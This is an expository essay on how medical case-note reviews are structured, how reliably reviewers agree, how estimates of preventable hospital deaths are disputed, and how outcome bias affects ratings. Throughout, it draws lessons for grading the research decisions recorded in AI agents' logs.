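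The next step depends on the score. Reviewers using Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Mortality structured judgement review tool* also judge whether the death was more than 50% likely to have been avoidable. No further action follows if the overall score is 3 or above and the reviewer found no problem that harmed or probably harmed the patient. Otherwise the case can go to a meeting for discussion. At the trust that Marshall and Tansley describe, a senior doctor in each division signs off the reviews. A death that was more likely than not due to problems in care enters the trust's process for safety incidents, which can lead to an investigation. That process puts learning about systems ahead of assigning blame, and Marshall and Tansley admit that it conflicts in some respects with established mortality review.

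This arrangement is better at correcting harsh scores than lenient ones, because people at the meeting can object if a reviewer is too severe, but a case scored too generously closes and nobody looks at it again. A second review of a few randomly chosen passes would show how often this happens. Marcin and colleagues think that structured implicit forms are suitable for comparing large groups of patients, but not for identifying good or bad care in individual cases. Hospitals routinely use the SJR for individual cases, which seems defensible as long as a low score leads only to a closer look.

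### The RAND forms

Hutchinson and colleagues drew on forms from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the 1980s Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed amount per case, which gave them a reason to spend less on care. *Changes in quality of care for five diseases measured by implicit review* (Rubenstein, Kahn and colleagues, 1990) applied a structured form to the charts of 1,366 patients from before and after the change. The share who received poor or very poor care fell from 25% to 12%, but the share discharged too soon and in unstable condition rose from 4% to 7%. The researchers would have missed this increase if they had recorded only an overall score.

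Rubin and colleagues then adapted the form for use with any medical or surgical condition. Broder and colleagues designed the 2002 outpatient form around a framework they drew from the literature and revised with an expert panel. Physicians are supposed to have formal training before using either form.

An emergency-care form adapted from RAND's shows the logic of the items. The reviewer rates how well the physician:

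- gathered information about the urgent problem
- put that information together and reached suitable diagnoses
- chose the first treatments and orders
- planned where the patient would go next and who would follow up

A fifth item covers the care as a whole. The physician reviewer doesn't need a list of correct tests or drugs, so the same five items work for a seizure or a broken arm.

Each item has seven points, from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate." In the definitions that Marcin and colleagues took from RAND, a 7 is the best care imaginable in an average US emergency department, a 4 is just barely acceptable, and a 1 is malpractice. The other points are defined mostly by comparison with their neighbors. A 6 is slightly worse than a 7, and a 5 is slightly better than a 4, but the definitions don't explain the gap between 5 and 6. RAND's reviewers compare the care with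 an imagined average hospital, whereas Hutchinson and colleagues' reviewers count lapses and consider whether they could have done harm. A count is easier for someone else to check, but reviewers must agree on which lapses are significant.

### The Harvard two-stage screen

Expert review is slow, and even the emergency-care form took about 15 minutes per chart. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which looked for injuries caused by medical care in New York hospitals in the 1980s, saved experts' time by working in two stages. Nurses and records staff first checked each chart for a fixed set of warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. Physicians then read only the charts with a warning sign and judged whether treatment, rather than the disease, had caused an injury. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) analyzes 7,533 pairs of such judgments, apparently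 from this study, made independently by 127 physicians.

Reviewers in later studies still judged what had caused an injury. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 8,400 records in which reviewers used one six-point scale to rate whether health care or the disease had caused the injury, and another to rate how preventable it was.

The Harvard question is about causes, and even the right treatment can injure a patient, as with the risky heart operation. Reviewers therefore need a separate question about whether the care was substandard. In their 2010 comparison, Hutchinson and colleagues point out another weakness of the two-stage method. Physicians know that the first reader flagged every chart they receive, so they may judge the care more harshly.

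| Instrument | What it fixes | What it leaves to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **RAND forms** | Aspects of care, scale, training | How good each aspect was, compared with an average hospital |
| **Harvard two-stage method** | Warning signs, order of reading, the question of cause | Whether treatment caused the injury and whether the care was substandard |
| **Structured Judgement Review** | Phases, scale, written comments, a separate overall score | What counts as good care in each phase, and how much each lapse matters |

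### What checklists and experts each miss

The first Harvard stage is an explicit review and the second is an implicit one. Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) compared the two kinds of review on the same 1,025 Medicare patients, aged 65 or over, from 42 hospitals in California and Connecticut. Nurses reviewed the charts against explicit criteria, while physicians used their own judgment. *Health Care Quality*, a US government summary of the study, lists the largest discrepancies.

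| | Physicians found it, nurses did not | Nurses found it, physicians did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Complications** | Up to 14% of cases (such as medication-related errors) | Up to 30% (reopening of a surgical site) |
| **Problems with quality** | Up to 31% (bleeding after a procedure) | Up to 52% (falls and hip fractures in the hospital among surgical patients) |

These are the highest figures for any type of complication, so the typical discrepancy was smaller. The study had no third source to establish which group was right, so some of what one group "missed" may have been the other group's false alarms. Still, the pattern makes sense. A fall in the hospital is easy to put on a list, but a physician thinking about the operation may not regard it as a failure of care. It is hard to write a criterion for when bleeding after a procedure reflects poor care, because that depends on the patient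 and the procedure.

The discrepancies show how a two-stage review can miss problems. If physicians had seen only the charts these nurses flagged, they would not have found the problems in the table's middle column. The Harvard screeners used a different list, so they could have missed more or fewer. Anyone who screens records before expert review should also send the experts some of the unflagged ones.

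Explicit scores also tend to bunch near the top. In the comparison by Hutchinson and colleagues, hospitals generally did well on the explicit criteria, and the implicit scores varied more. Marcin and colleagues had a nurse apply explicit criteria to 271 children's visits. For seizures with fever, the median score was 90 out of a possible 90. Most of those physicians had done everything on the list, so it could not separate ordinary care from excellent care.

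An expert can also notice things that nobody thought to list. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a review of stroke care in eight English hospitals, in which "do not resuscitate" orders turned out to influence patients' outcomes. The researchers had not expected this, and thought only expert reviewers would have identified it.

Explicit criteria are easier to apply consistently. Reviewers from the same profession agreed more closely when they scored the criteria than when they made overall judgments (ICCs of 0.61 to 0.88, against 0.46 to 0.52), and non-clinical staff could apply the criteria reasonably well. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend using both methods. For an agent log, a program could check whether the agent ran a control experiment, and an expert could judge whether it was the right control.

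### Testing a form against medication errors

A form's scores may have little to do with the quality of care, so researchers need to check them against evidence of quality that does not come from the same reviewers. In *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues (2007) tested the five-item emergency form against medication errors. Deaths would have been useless as a test because only one of the 178 children died.

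The children were the most urgent cases at four rural emergency departments in California. Two specialists in pediatric emergency medicine rated each chart, without training or instructions on how to score the items. The five ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35. Separately, two pharmacists looked for prescribing errors by the physician, such as a wrong dose or an unsuitable drug. They found errors for 34 of the 129 children who had medication orders.

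Children with an error had an average total score of 26.5, compared with 28.0 for children without one. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076). The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 points lower to 0.2 points higher for children with an error. (The paper's abstract gives the averages as 26.0 and 28.5, but the confidence interval centers on a difference of 1.5 points, which fits the main text.) Even if the difference is real, it is small. Given the spread of scores in the study, a randomly chosen child without an error would outscore one with an error only about 60% of the time, versus 50% if there were no difference.

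The test could make the form look worse or better than it is. Prescribing is only one part of emergency care, and a physician who makes an excellent diagnosis can still get a dose wrong, so even a perfect form would not track medication errors closely. But the reviewers may have noticed some of the errors in the charts and lowered their scores accordingly, in which case the two measures were not independent. Dharmar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The 2018 follow-up by Marcin and colleagues calls the 2007 link with medication errors "significant," which it was not.

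Dharmar and colleagues also asked the reviewers how likely they would be to want the physician to treat their own child. The correlation between the reviewers' average answer and their average total was 0.95, which mostly shows that people who have just rated a physician's care highly will say they would use that physician. The correlations between one reviewer's total and the other reviewer's answer were lower, at 0.47 and 0.36.

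The larger follow-up covered 620 randomly chosen visits to 12 emergency departments, with four reviewers for each chart. Totals on the form correlated only weakly with the explicit scores for four conditions (0.24 to 0.38), and the lowest correlation, for seizures with fever, was not quite significant. The correlations were weak partly because the explicit scores were bunched together. The form probably measures something real about care, but neither study shows that an individual low score is right.

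Rubenstein and colleagues tested the RAND form differently, by comparing ratings of care with deaths. Of the patients whose care was rated very good, 17% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 30% of those whose care was rated very poor. If the reviewers knew who had died, though, outcome bias could have produced some of this gap. Hutchinson and colleagues found no such gap with their form. Care scored 3 or lower for 18% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived.

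### Does the structure help?

The usual argument for a form is that it makes reviewers more consistent. The Royal College of Physicians' *Project information* page describes the SJR as a validated method whose explicit statements allow a reproducible judgment. Dharmar and colleagues state, citing two surveys of earlier research, that structured review is more reliable than unstructured review. But studies that use a form may have different cases and better-trained reviewers than studies that don't.

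A direct test of whether a form improves agreement would have two groups review the same charts, one with the form and one without it. None of the studies above did this. The 2010 comparison by Hutchinson and colleagues comes closest, but it compared structured implicit review with explicit criteria. It showed that criteria improve agreement, but did not test whether a form does. Training has no clear effect in these studies either. Marcin and colleagues gave their reviewers a day of training and defined the scale, yet agreement was lower than in the 2007 study, which did neither. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that training is useless.

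There is better evidence that reviewers can explain their scores when a form requires it. Hutchinson and colleagues measured this directly and found that reviewers' comments mostly supported their scores and often identified where care had gone wrong. They did not compare these comments with what reviewers would have written on a blank page. Still, the written reasons in the COPD case let a reader see that the overall score was too generous and dispute it. That may be reason enough to use a form for grading agent logs, even if it doesn't make graders agree more often.

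### Three items for a research decision

The items on the emergency form adapt fairly easily to the agent that dropped its hypothesis after one small test. The item on gathering information becomes a question about evidence, the one on reaching a diagnosis becomes a question about explanations, and the one on planning the patient's next steps becomes a question about the rest of the budget. The definitions below use the SJR's five-point scale.

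| Item | 1: Very poor | 3: Adequate | 5: Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the evidence enough to abandon this line?** | The result hardly changed the odds, and a better test was affordable | The result made the hypothesis unlikely, but an easy check remained | The test would almost certainly have detected an effect large enough to matter |
| **Did the agent consider other explanations for the result?** | It accepted the result despite an obvious possible fault in the test | It identified the main alternatives but did not check them | It checked every alternative that could have changed the decision |
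| **Was stopping a good use of the remaining time and money?** | It had plenty left and nothing better to spend it on | It moved to a line of similar promise | It moved to a clearly better line and recorded what would justify coming back |

For the first item, a grader might give a 1 and write, "The test had a 40% chance of detecting a real effect, so the hypothesis was still about 21% likely, and most of the budget was left." Someone who disagrees can check each part of that sentence against the log.

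The third item could still get a high score. If the agent had another hypothesis of equal value with a 60% chance of being true, dropping the first one at 21% would be sensible, even though the evidence against it was weak. The overall grade should then be fairly good, which is another reason not to average the items.

NCEPOD's distinction between clinical and organizational care would also let a grader record a system fault, such as a context summary that left out the 40% figure, separately from the agent's decision.

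## How often reviewers agree, and what disagreement does to the findings

Two graders could use the same form to score the same dropped hypothesis and still give it a 1 and a 4. Researchers measure how often this happens with medical charts by having several reviewers read the same charts independently. Individual reviewers mostly agree poorly on the overall quality of care and on whether a death was preventable. Their disagreement makes verdicts on single cases unreliable and can distort counts of bad care across a hospital or country.

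### What the studies found

Goldman's 1992 review of peer assessments found an average weighted kappa of 0.31, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*. (A weighted kappa gives partial credit when two reviewers choose neighboring points on a scale.) A later systematic review by Lilford and colleagues found kappas from 0.32 to 0.70. Reviewers agreed more when they applied explicit criteria than when they used their own judgment, and more about outcomes than about errors in the process of care. The true figures may be lower, because researchers who find poor agreement may be less likely to publish it.

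*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) also found that reviewers agreed more about outcomes than about process. Geriatricians and geriatric nurse practitioners reviewed the records of 313 frail older adults at eight sites of a managed care program, and the researchers randomly assigned two reviewers to each of 180 charts. The reviewers made structured implicit judgments about the care and its results, both overall and for eight conditions such as arthritis. Five outcome measures but no process measures reached a reliability above 0.40. The paper's recommended remedies include putting more emphasis on outcomes. A health plan could reasonably do that to get a general picture of its care, but decision review has to grade the choice separately from the result, so it depends on the less reliable kind of judgment.

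Agreement about process also varies with the disease. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, 12 physicians carried out 496 reviews of 70 patients' records from Veterans Affairs clinics and hospitals, judging a year of treatment at a time. The reliability of a single review was 0.46 for diabetes and hypertension, where evidence on good treatment is well developed. For COPD and a group of acute conditions, it was between 0.16 and 0.26.

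Reviewers have similar trouble agreeing on whether better care would have prevented a death, which is the question hospitals and governments ask most often. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, analyzed two sets of reviews. In one, 22 British specialists read the notes of 191 patients over 65 who had died after admission for breathing problems. In the other, 13 American physicians read the notes of 111 patients who had died in Veterans Affairs hospitals. A single review had a reliability of 0.27 in the British set and 0.23 in the American one. Reliability was almost the same whether reviewers used a five-point scale or gave a percentage from 0 to 100.

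*Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) covers 23 studies from 1985 to 2017. Kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 for whether a death was preventable, and from 0.21 to 0.76 for injuries caused by care. Some of this range is hard to explain. Reviewers in a Utah and Colorado study and in a Canadian study both judged whether an injury was more likely than not preventable, using the same kind of six-point scale, but kappa was about 0.2 in the first study and 0.69 in the second. A hospital therefore has to measure how reliable its own reviews are rather than use a figure from another study.

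These studies are less independent than their number suggests, since Timothy Hofer, a physician at the University of Michigan, helped write several of them. But a separate group in Canada found even lower agreement. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated each of 480 deaths at the Ottawa Hospital, and the reliability of a single rating was 0.14. The physicians all worked from the same prepared summary of each case instead of the chart, so differences in what they noticed in a long record can't explain the disagreement.

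Much higher agreement is possible on narrower questions. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes reviewers who classified non-technical errors in 430 deaths of surgical patients. After a first pilot and refinement of the tool, kappa was 0.85 for errors in decision-making and 0.92 for errors in leadership, but 0.69 for all four categories together. Reviewers can evidently agree on whether a case contains a predefined type of error, but they may not agree on how serious the error was or whether it caused the patient's death.

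### Where the disagreement comes from

With enough overlapping reviews, a statistical model can divide the variation in ratings among its sources. In their 2016 study, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found these shares for the five-point scale.

| Source of variation in the ratings | British reviews | American reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Real differences between cases** | 27% | 23% |
| **Some reviewers being stricter than others** | 14% | 17% |
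| **Everything else** | 58% | 60% |

The top row is the reliability of a single review. It can be low because the bottom two rows are large or because the cases hardly differ. In the 1997 study of older adults, one of three causes of poor reliability was that reviewers could not tell cases apart on the quality of management. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, reviewers were no more consistent about diabetes than about COPD, but reliability was higher for diabetes (0.46 versus 0.20) because the diabetes patients' care varied more. At a reliability of 0.46, the real variation is 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 times as large as the noise, and at 0.20 it is only 0.25 times as large. With the same amount of noise, the quality of care would therefore have to vary more than three times as much among the diabetes patients.

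Training reviewers to rate more alike does little about this problem. If all the patients received similar care, reliability would be close to zero even with excellent reviewers, and there would be nothing to fix. If the care did differ, the form needs more specific questions to reveal the differences. Someone testing a form can tell these situations apart by including a few cases of known good and bad care and checking whether the ratings separate them.

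Differences in strictness between reviewers are the easiest source of disagreement to correct. If reviewers receive their cases at random, an analyst can subtract each reviewer's average from that reviewer's scores. Without random assignment, the correction would also lower the scores given by a reviewer whose patients happened to receive better care. Removing strictness entirely from the British figures would raise the reliability only from 0.27 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.58) = 0.32.

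Professional background can shift scores in the same way. The 1997 study found a systematic difference between physicians and nurse practitioners and recommended adjusting for it. Adjustment makes sense if one profession is simply harsher. But in Weingart and colleagues' comparison, nurses and physicians found different problems in the same charts, though the nurses also used a different method. When the professions notice different things, it is better to report their scores separately, because an average hides useful information.

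Reviewers may also hold different views of good practice. In both sets of reviews of deaths, reviewers practiced on sample charts until their remaining disagreements were mostly of this kind, and no longer came from misunderstanding the form or overlooking part of the record. Adding more reviewers then gives a more stable estimate of how opinion is divided, but doesn't show which opinion is right. Settling the disagreement takes evidence about what works or, failing that, a decision before the review starts about which standard applies. For example, if two good researchers agree that an abandoned hypothesis still had a 21% chance of being true but disagree about whether that was worth another two days of computing, the organization paying for the computing has to decide.

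Some disagreement is just error. Two of the British reviewers marked three deaths as definitely preventable, then put the chance of preventing them at 0%, 4% and 5%, presumably because they read the scale backwards. Asking for the same judgment in two forms catches such slips with little extra work.

The large variation in the table's bottom row remains mostly unexplained. It combines reviewers' day-to-day inconsistency with their reactions to particular cases, as when a generally lenient physician is severe about missed blood clots. Separating the two would require reviewers to read some cases twice, and nobody did so in these studies. *Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement* (Te, 2021) tested whether selected attitudes of reviewers in an NHS study explained their judgments of care. The attitudes had no significant influence, and much of the variation remained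 unexplained after accounting for the reviewers' backgrounds and the patients' characteristics.

### How many reviewers a verdict needs

Averaging several independent reviews reduces the noise from strictness and inconsistency alike. If the real differences between cases have a variance of 1 and the noise in a single review has a variance of 3, the reliability is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. With *k* reviewers the noise in their average falls to 3/*k*, while the differences between cases stay the same. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses this in terms of the single-reviewer reliability *r*:

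reliability of the average of *k* reviewers = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

For two reviewers and *r* = 0.25, this gives 0.50/1.25 = 0.40.

| Number of reviewers | If one reviewer has 0.25 | If one reviewer has 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| **2** | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| **7** | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| **12** | 0.80 | 0.91 |

In the first column, the second reviewer adds 0.15, while the last five together add 0.10. According to the 2019 review by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, a high-stakes decision requires 8 to 17 reviews when kappa is 0.35. By the formula, those numbers correspond to reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. At 15 minutes a chart, as with the emergency-care form, 12 reviews would take three hours of physicians' time for one patient. A hospital might do this for a disputed death but is unlikely to do it for every death.

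A published reliability coefficient can mislead if readers can't tell how many reviewers it covers. The 2019 review lists a reliability of 0.34 for the original study of the American deaths, while the later analysis of the same deaths found 0.23 for a single review. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two such reviews would give 0.37, so the 0.34 probably describes a pair. The Ottawa figures are harder to reconcile, because Kobewka and colleagues report 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four, but the formula gives only 0.39 for four.

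The formula also assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. If they talk before scoring, or all make the same mistake, the average of their scores will look more trustworthy than it is. Twelve reviewers who all judge the care more harshly because the patient died would produce a stable score that is too low.

### How errors inflate rare findings

Reviewers who judge most decisions correctly can still produce a list of bad decisions that is mostly wrong. Suppose that 2% of an agent's decisions are bad, and that a reviewer flags 70% of the bad ones and 8% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the reviewer flags 14 of the 20 bad ones and about 78 of the 980 sound ones. The reviewer therefore reports that 9.2% of decisions were bad, more than four times the true rate. Only about 15% of the 92 flags are correct.

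A second grader with the same error rates could read just the 92 flagged decisions. If the two graders make their errors independently, the second would confirm about 16 of them, of which 10 would be bad. About 61% of the confirmed flags would be correct, but the two-step review would miss half of the 20 bad decisions.

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the overall count without knowing which flags are wrong. The true rate is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate: (9.24 − 8)/(70 − 8) = 2%. The false-alarm rate is hard to measure, and when bad decisions are rare, a small error in it can greatly change the result. With the same flags, a false-alarm rate of 7% would imply that 3.6% of decisions were bad, while a rate of 9% would imply 0.4%, a ninefold difference.

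Kobewka and colleagues argue that most studies have overestimated preventable deaths for this reason. Their own reviewers, however, seem to have underestimated them. Four fifths of the ratings in Ottawa were zero on a scale from 0 to 100, and only 2.6% were above 50. The researchers fitted a model that sorted the deaths into two groups by the pattern of their four ratings, with 8.4% in a group they called "possibly preventable". By this model, a single reviewer rated only 25% of the deaths in that group above 50, and 0.6% of the others. About 79% of ratings above 50 were therefore correct, compared with 15% in the example above.

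These figures are rough, because the model had no outside evidence of which deaths were preventable and the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate ran from 0.3% to 45%. Still, they show that an analyst can't tell from poor agreement whether a count is too high or too low. Reviewers will overcount a rare problem if they flag cases freely and may miss most of it if they hesitate to criticize.

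### Hayward and Hofer on preventable deaths

The best-known dispute over such a count began in 1999, when the US Institute of Medicine estimated from two chart-review studies that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* found from the documentation that nobody had formally assessed how reliable the judgments about preventability were.

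Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer made that assessment in 2001, in a paper subtitled "Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". The American deaths described above come from this study, which began with 179 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. The study excluded patients admitted only for comfort care, those with advanced cancer, and two patients who had not died in the hospital, which left 111. The 13 physicians completed 383 reviews on a structured implicit form. For each patient, they judged whether better care could have prevented the death, both on a five-point scale and as a percentage.

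The initial results resembled those of earlier studies. *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, from KFF Health News, reports that reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. After adjusting for the variability of the ratings and for a few very high ones that pulled up the average, Hayward and Hofer estimated that with optimal care 0.5% of the patients would have been alive and in good condition three months later. Newspapers extrapolated this to a national total of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

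Two changes produce the fall from 6% to 0.5%. The first is to count only patients who would have lived three months. This changes what the study measures, and whether it is right depends on how much a few more weeks of life should count. The second is to correct for noise in the reviewers' ratings. With a reliability of 0.25, a high rating from one reviewer is more likely to reflect an unusual reviewer than an unusual death. If the average rating is 15% and one reviewer puts a death at 60%, a simple estimate of what reviewers in general would say is 15 + 0.25 × (60 − 15) = 26%, so the death no longer counts as more likely than not preventable.

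The 2016 study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues shows the effect of the noise alone, without the three-month condition. Reviewers rated the death probably or definitely preventable in 8.6% of the American reviews and 9.3% of the British ones. Once differences between reviewers and the remaining error were removed, fewer than 1% of deaths in either set stayed in those categories. In the British set, the adjustment narrowed the middle half of the percentage ratings from 3–28% to 7–18%, while the median moved only from 10% to 11%. Disagreement between reviewers produced most of the high ratings and many of the very low ones.

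Lucian Leape, who had worked on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, replied within weeks in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He objected that elderly veterans at seven hospitals did not represent the country, that only 62 of the 111 patients had more than one review, and that 6% of 111 is about seven people. The small sample is a serious weakness, because seven deaths out of 111 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 13%, even before accounting for reviewer error.

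Leape also suspected, without direct evidence, that the reviewers wanted to show that things were not as bad as people said. He thought the raw figure of 6% was the most interesting result because it was close to the 8% in the Harvard study. But the two figures could be close because the same kind of error inflated both.

Two Harvard statisticians whom Leape consulted objected to how Hayward and Hofer had averaged the ratings. Hayward and Hofer had converted each rating to odds, averaged the logarithms of the odds, and converted the result back to a percentage, which gives a lower figure than a plain average. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of preventing a death at 1%, 5% and 50%. The plain average is 19%. As odds, the ratings are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of about 1 to 12, or 7.5%. The lower figure is a better summary if the reviewer who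 said 50% was mistaken, and the higher one is better if that reviewer saw something the others had missed, but we can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

Leape's most fundamental objection was that counting deaths misses the purpose of studying errors, which is to protect future patients. An error can deserve correction whether the patient would otherwise have lived three hours or three years. This is a good reason to study errors whose effects are uncertain, but it doesn't make a national death total more accurate.

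### The British estimates

Hogan, Healey and colleagues (2012) later studied the question with a much larger sample in *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals*. They took 100 random deaths in 2009 from each of ten hospital trusts, and seventeen recently retired doctors read the records. The doctors first judged whether a problem in care had contributed to the death, and found that it had in 131 of the 1,000 cases. They then rated preventability from 1 to 6, where 4 or more meant a better than even chance that the death was preventable. By that standard 52 deaths, or 5.2%, were preventable, which would mean nearly 12,000 a year in England. Earlier estimates had ranged from 840 to 40,000. The reviewers judged that about 60% of the 52 patients had less than a year to live.

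Second reviewers read a quarter of the records, and kappa for preventable deaths was 0.49. This is higher than in most earlier studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 0.8 because the double-reviewed records contained only 17 preventable deaths. Even a large study can estimate reviewer agreement imprecisely when the event is rare.

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, added 2,400 deaths from 24 more trusts in 2012 and 2013. By the same standard, 3.0% of these were avoidable, which brought the combined figure down to 3.6%. Kappa was 0.45 in 486 double reviews. They note that high reliability would take five or more reviewers per record. This fits the formula above, which gives a reliability of 0.80 for five reviewers when kappa is 0.45.

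It is unclear whether care improved between the two periods. The later patients were sicker, or at least their records listed more diseases. Orders not to resuscitate had become more visible in the notes, the wording of the question had changed slightly, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticize colleagues. The share of deaths with any sign of avoidability fell only from 11.3% to 9.4%, which could be due to chance. There was a larger change in how many of these deaths reviewers placed above the 50% line.

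Many deaths were close to that cutoff. Of the 123 avoidable deaths in the combined sample, 74 had a rating of 4, the lowest that counted, and another 101 deaths had a 3. The avoidable share would have fallen to 1.4% if reviewers had rated the 4s one point lower, and risen to 6.6% if they had rated the 3s one point higher. Reviewers rated only four of the 3,400 deaths "definitely" avoidable.

Hayward and Hofer adjusted for noise, but the Hogan studies instead had reviewers discuss with an expert the deaths they considered avoidable. This should remove some false alarms, but nobody discussed the avoidable deaths that reviewers had missed. The 3.6% therefore reflects the conclusions of trained reviewers with some supervision. A statistical adjustment like the one for the 2016 study would probably lower it.

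Hospitals' own figures vary even more. In the first year of national reporting, trusts judged between 0% and 13% of deaths more likely than not due to problems in care, according to *NHS ‘Learning from Deaths’ reports*, and 22 of the 222 trusts gave no figure. For the United States, AHRQ PSNet, a government website on patient safety, summarizes a later meta-analysis that estimated about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year. About 7,150 of those deaths were among patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months. These numbers are well below the Institute of Medicine's.

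Every count of this kind also depends on the choice of a 50% cutoff. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, consider 100 patients who died, each of whom had a 20% chance of being saved. Better care would have saved about 20 of them, but a count that includes only patients with a chance above 50% gives zero. If each had a 60% chance, the count gives 100 instead of 60. They recommend multiplying the average percentage by the number of deaths.

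The two methods can give very different answers from the same reviews. After the adjustment, fewer than 1% of the British deaths in the 2016 study were more likely than not preventable, but the average estimated probability of preventability was 17.5%. Taken literally, that average means that better care would have saved about one patient in six. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reject the literal reading because physicians estimate such probabilities badly and nobody has shown that their percentages can be used for more than ranking the cases. They would rather ask reviewers how good the care was than estimate how many patients better care would have saved. Graders of research agents could do the same, since it is easier to say whether an agent tested its hypothesis properly than to estimate the chance that a better test would have led to a discovery.

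### Two defenses of chart review

Defenders of chart review can fairly reply that a low kappa need not mean poor reviewers, because kappa falls when reviewers are looking for something rare. The graders in the earlier example catch 70% of bad decisions and wrongly flag 8% of sound ones. If two such graders make their errors independently, their kappa depends heavily on how common bad decisions are.

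| Share of decisions that are bad | Agreement between the two graders | Kappa | Share of one grader's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 85% | 0.09 | 15% |
| **10%** | 83% | 0.28 | 49% |
| **50%** | 72% | 0.40 | 90% |

The graders are equally skilled in every row, so a kappa of 0.09 does not show that they are worse than graders elsewhere with a kappa of 0.40. Lilford and colleagues also found this link between kappa and the frequency of poor care in published studies. But the last column falls along with kappa, so a low kappa can be a good reason not to act on a single flag even when it is a poor measure of the graders' skill. Under the reporting standard *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, researchers should describe how they improved the reliability of their reviews. Readers also need to know how common the finding was.

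The other defense is that averages over many cases can be sound even when single ratings are not. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of 0.25. One reviewer's rating of one case will typically be off by about 0.87 points (the square root of 0.75), but the average of 100 randomly chosen cases, each rated once by a different reviewer, has a standard error of 0.1 points. A hospital could use such an average to see whether its care had improved since last year.

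This works only if the cases are spread over many reviewers. If one person reads all 100, that person's strictness affects every rating and does not average out. If strictness accounts for 14% of the variance, as in the British data, it would typically shift the hospital's average by 0.37 points, several times the standard error. For their 2012 study, Hogan and colleagues had two reviewers read all the records from each hospital. For the 2015 study, they deliberately divided each trust's deaths among several reviewers from different specialties.

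A larger sample does not correct a count of rare findings either. If a grader wrongly flags 8% of sound decisions, reviewing 100,000 decisions will produce a very precise estimate that is still more than four times too high. Relying on a large sample works for average ratings, and for comparisons between groups if the reviewers and the bias are the same in each. Estimating the absolute number of bad decisions requires measuring the false-alarm rate separately.

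Comparing hospitals takes many reviews because they differ so little. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated in 2019, from the one study that allowed a calculation, that telling hospitals apart reliably could take 200 to 300 reviews per hospital. In 2015 the British government planned to rank about 160 hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year, or roughly 13 each. Abel and Lyratzopoulos pointed out that if 5% of deaths were preventable, this would yield an average of less than one preventable death per hospital. Even if an algorithm could select deaths of which half were preventable, and all hospitals were equally good, chance alone would give the worst-looking hospital more than five times as many preventable deaths as the best-looking one.

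## How knowing the outcome changes the grade

Knowing how a case ended can push all reviewers' ratings in the same direction, and adding reviewers cannot correct an error they all share. Researchers measure this effect by describing a decision and the information the decision-maker had, then attaching different endings to the description. If they assign the endings at random, any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the ending.

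### The same operation with two endings

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions, including the decision to perform the heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

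Every student rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by giving each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which are large for a psychology experiment.

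Believing that outcomes shouldn't count did not prevent the effect. When Baron and Hershey questioned eight of their students afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not affect the rating, but their own ratings had favored the successes. Four students thought they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Readers of a medical story might still suspect that the physician knew more than the story mentions. Baron and Hershey dealt with this by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where everyone knows the odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, the same gamble scored 9.9 points higher on average when it won. The rejected option's result also mattered. A man who took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Developers who rerun an agent from a decision point can likewise learn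 how a rejected option would have turned out. A grader who learns that the rejected experiment would have worked may mark the agent down for failing to foresee a result it had no way of knowing.

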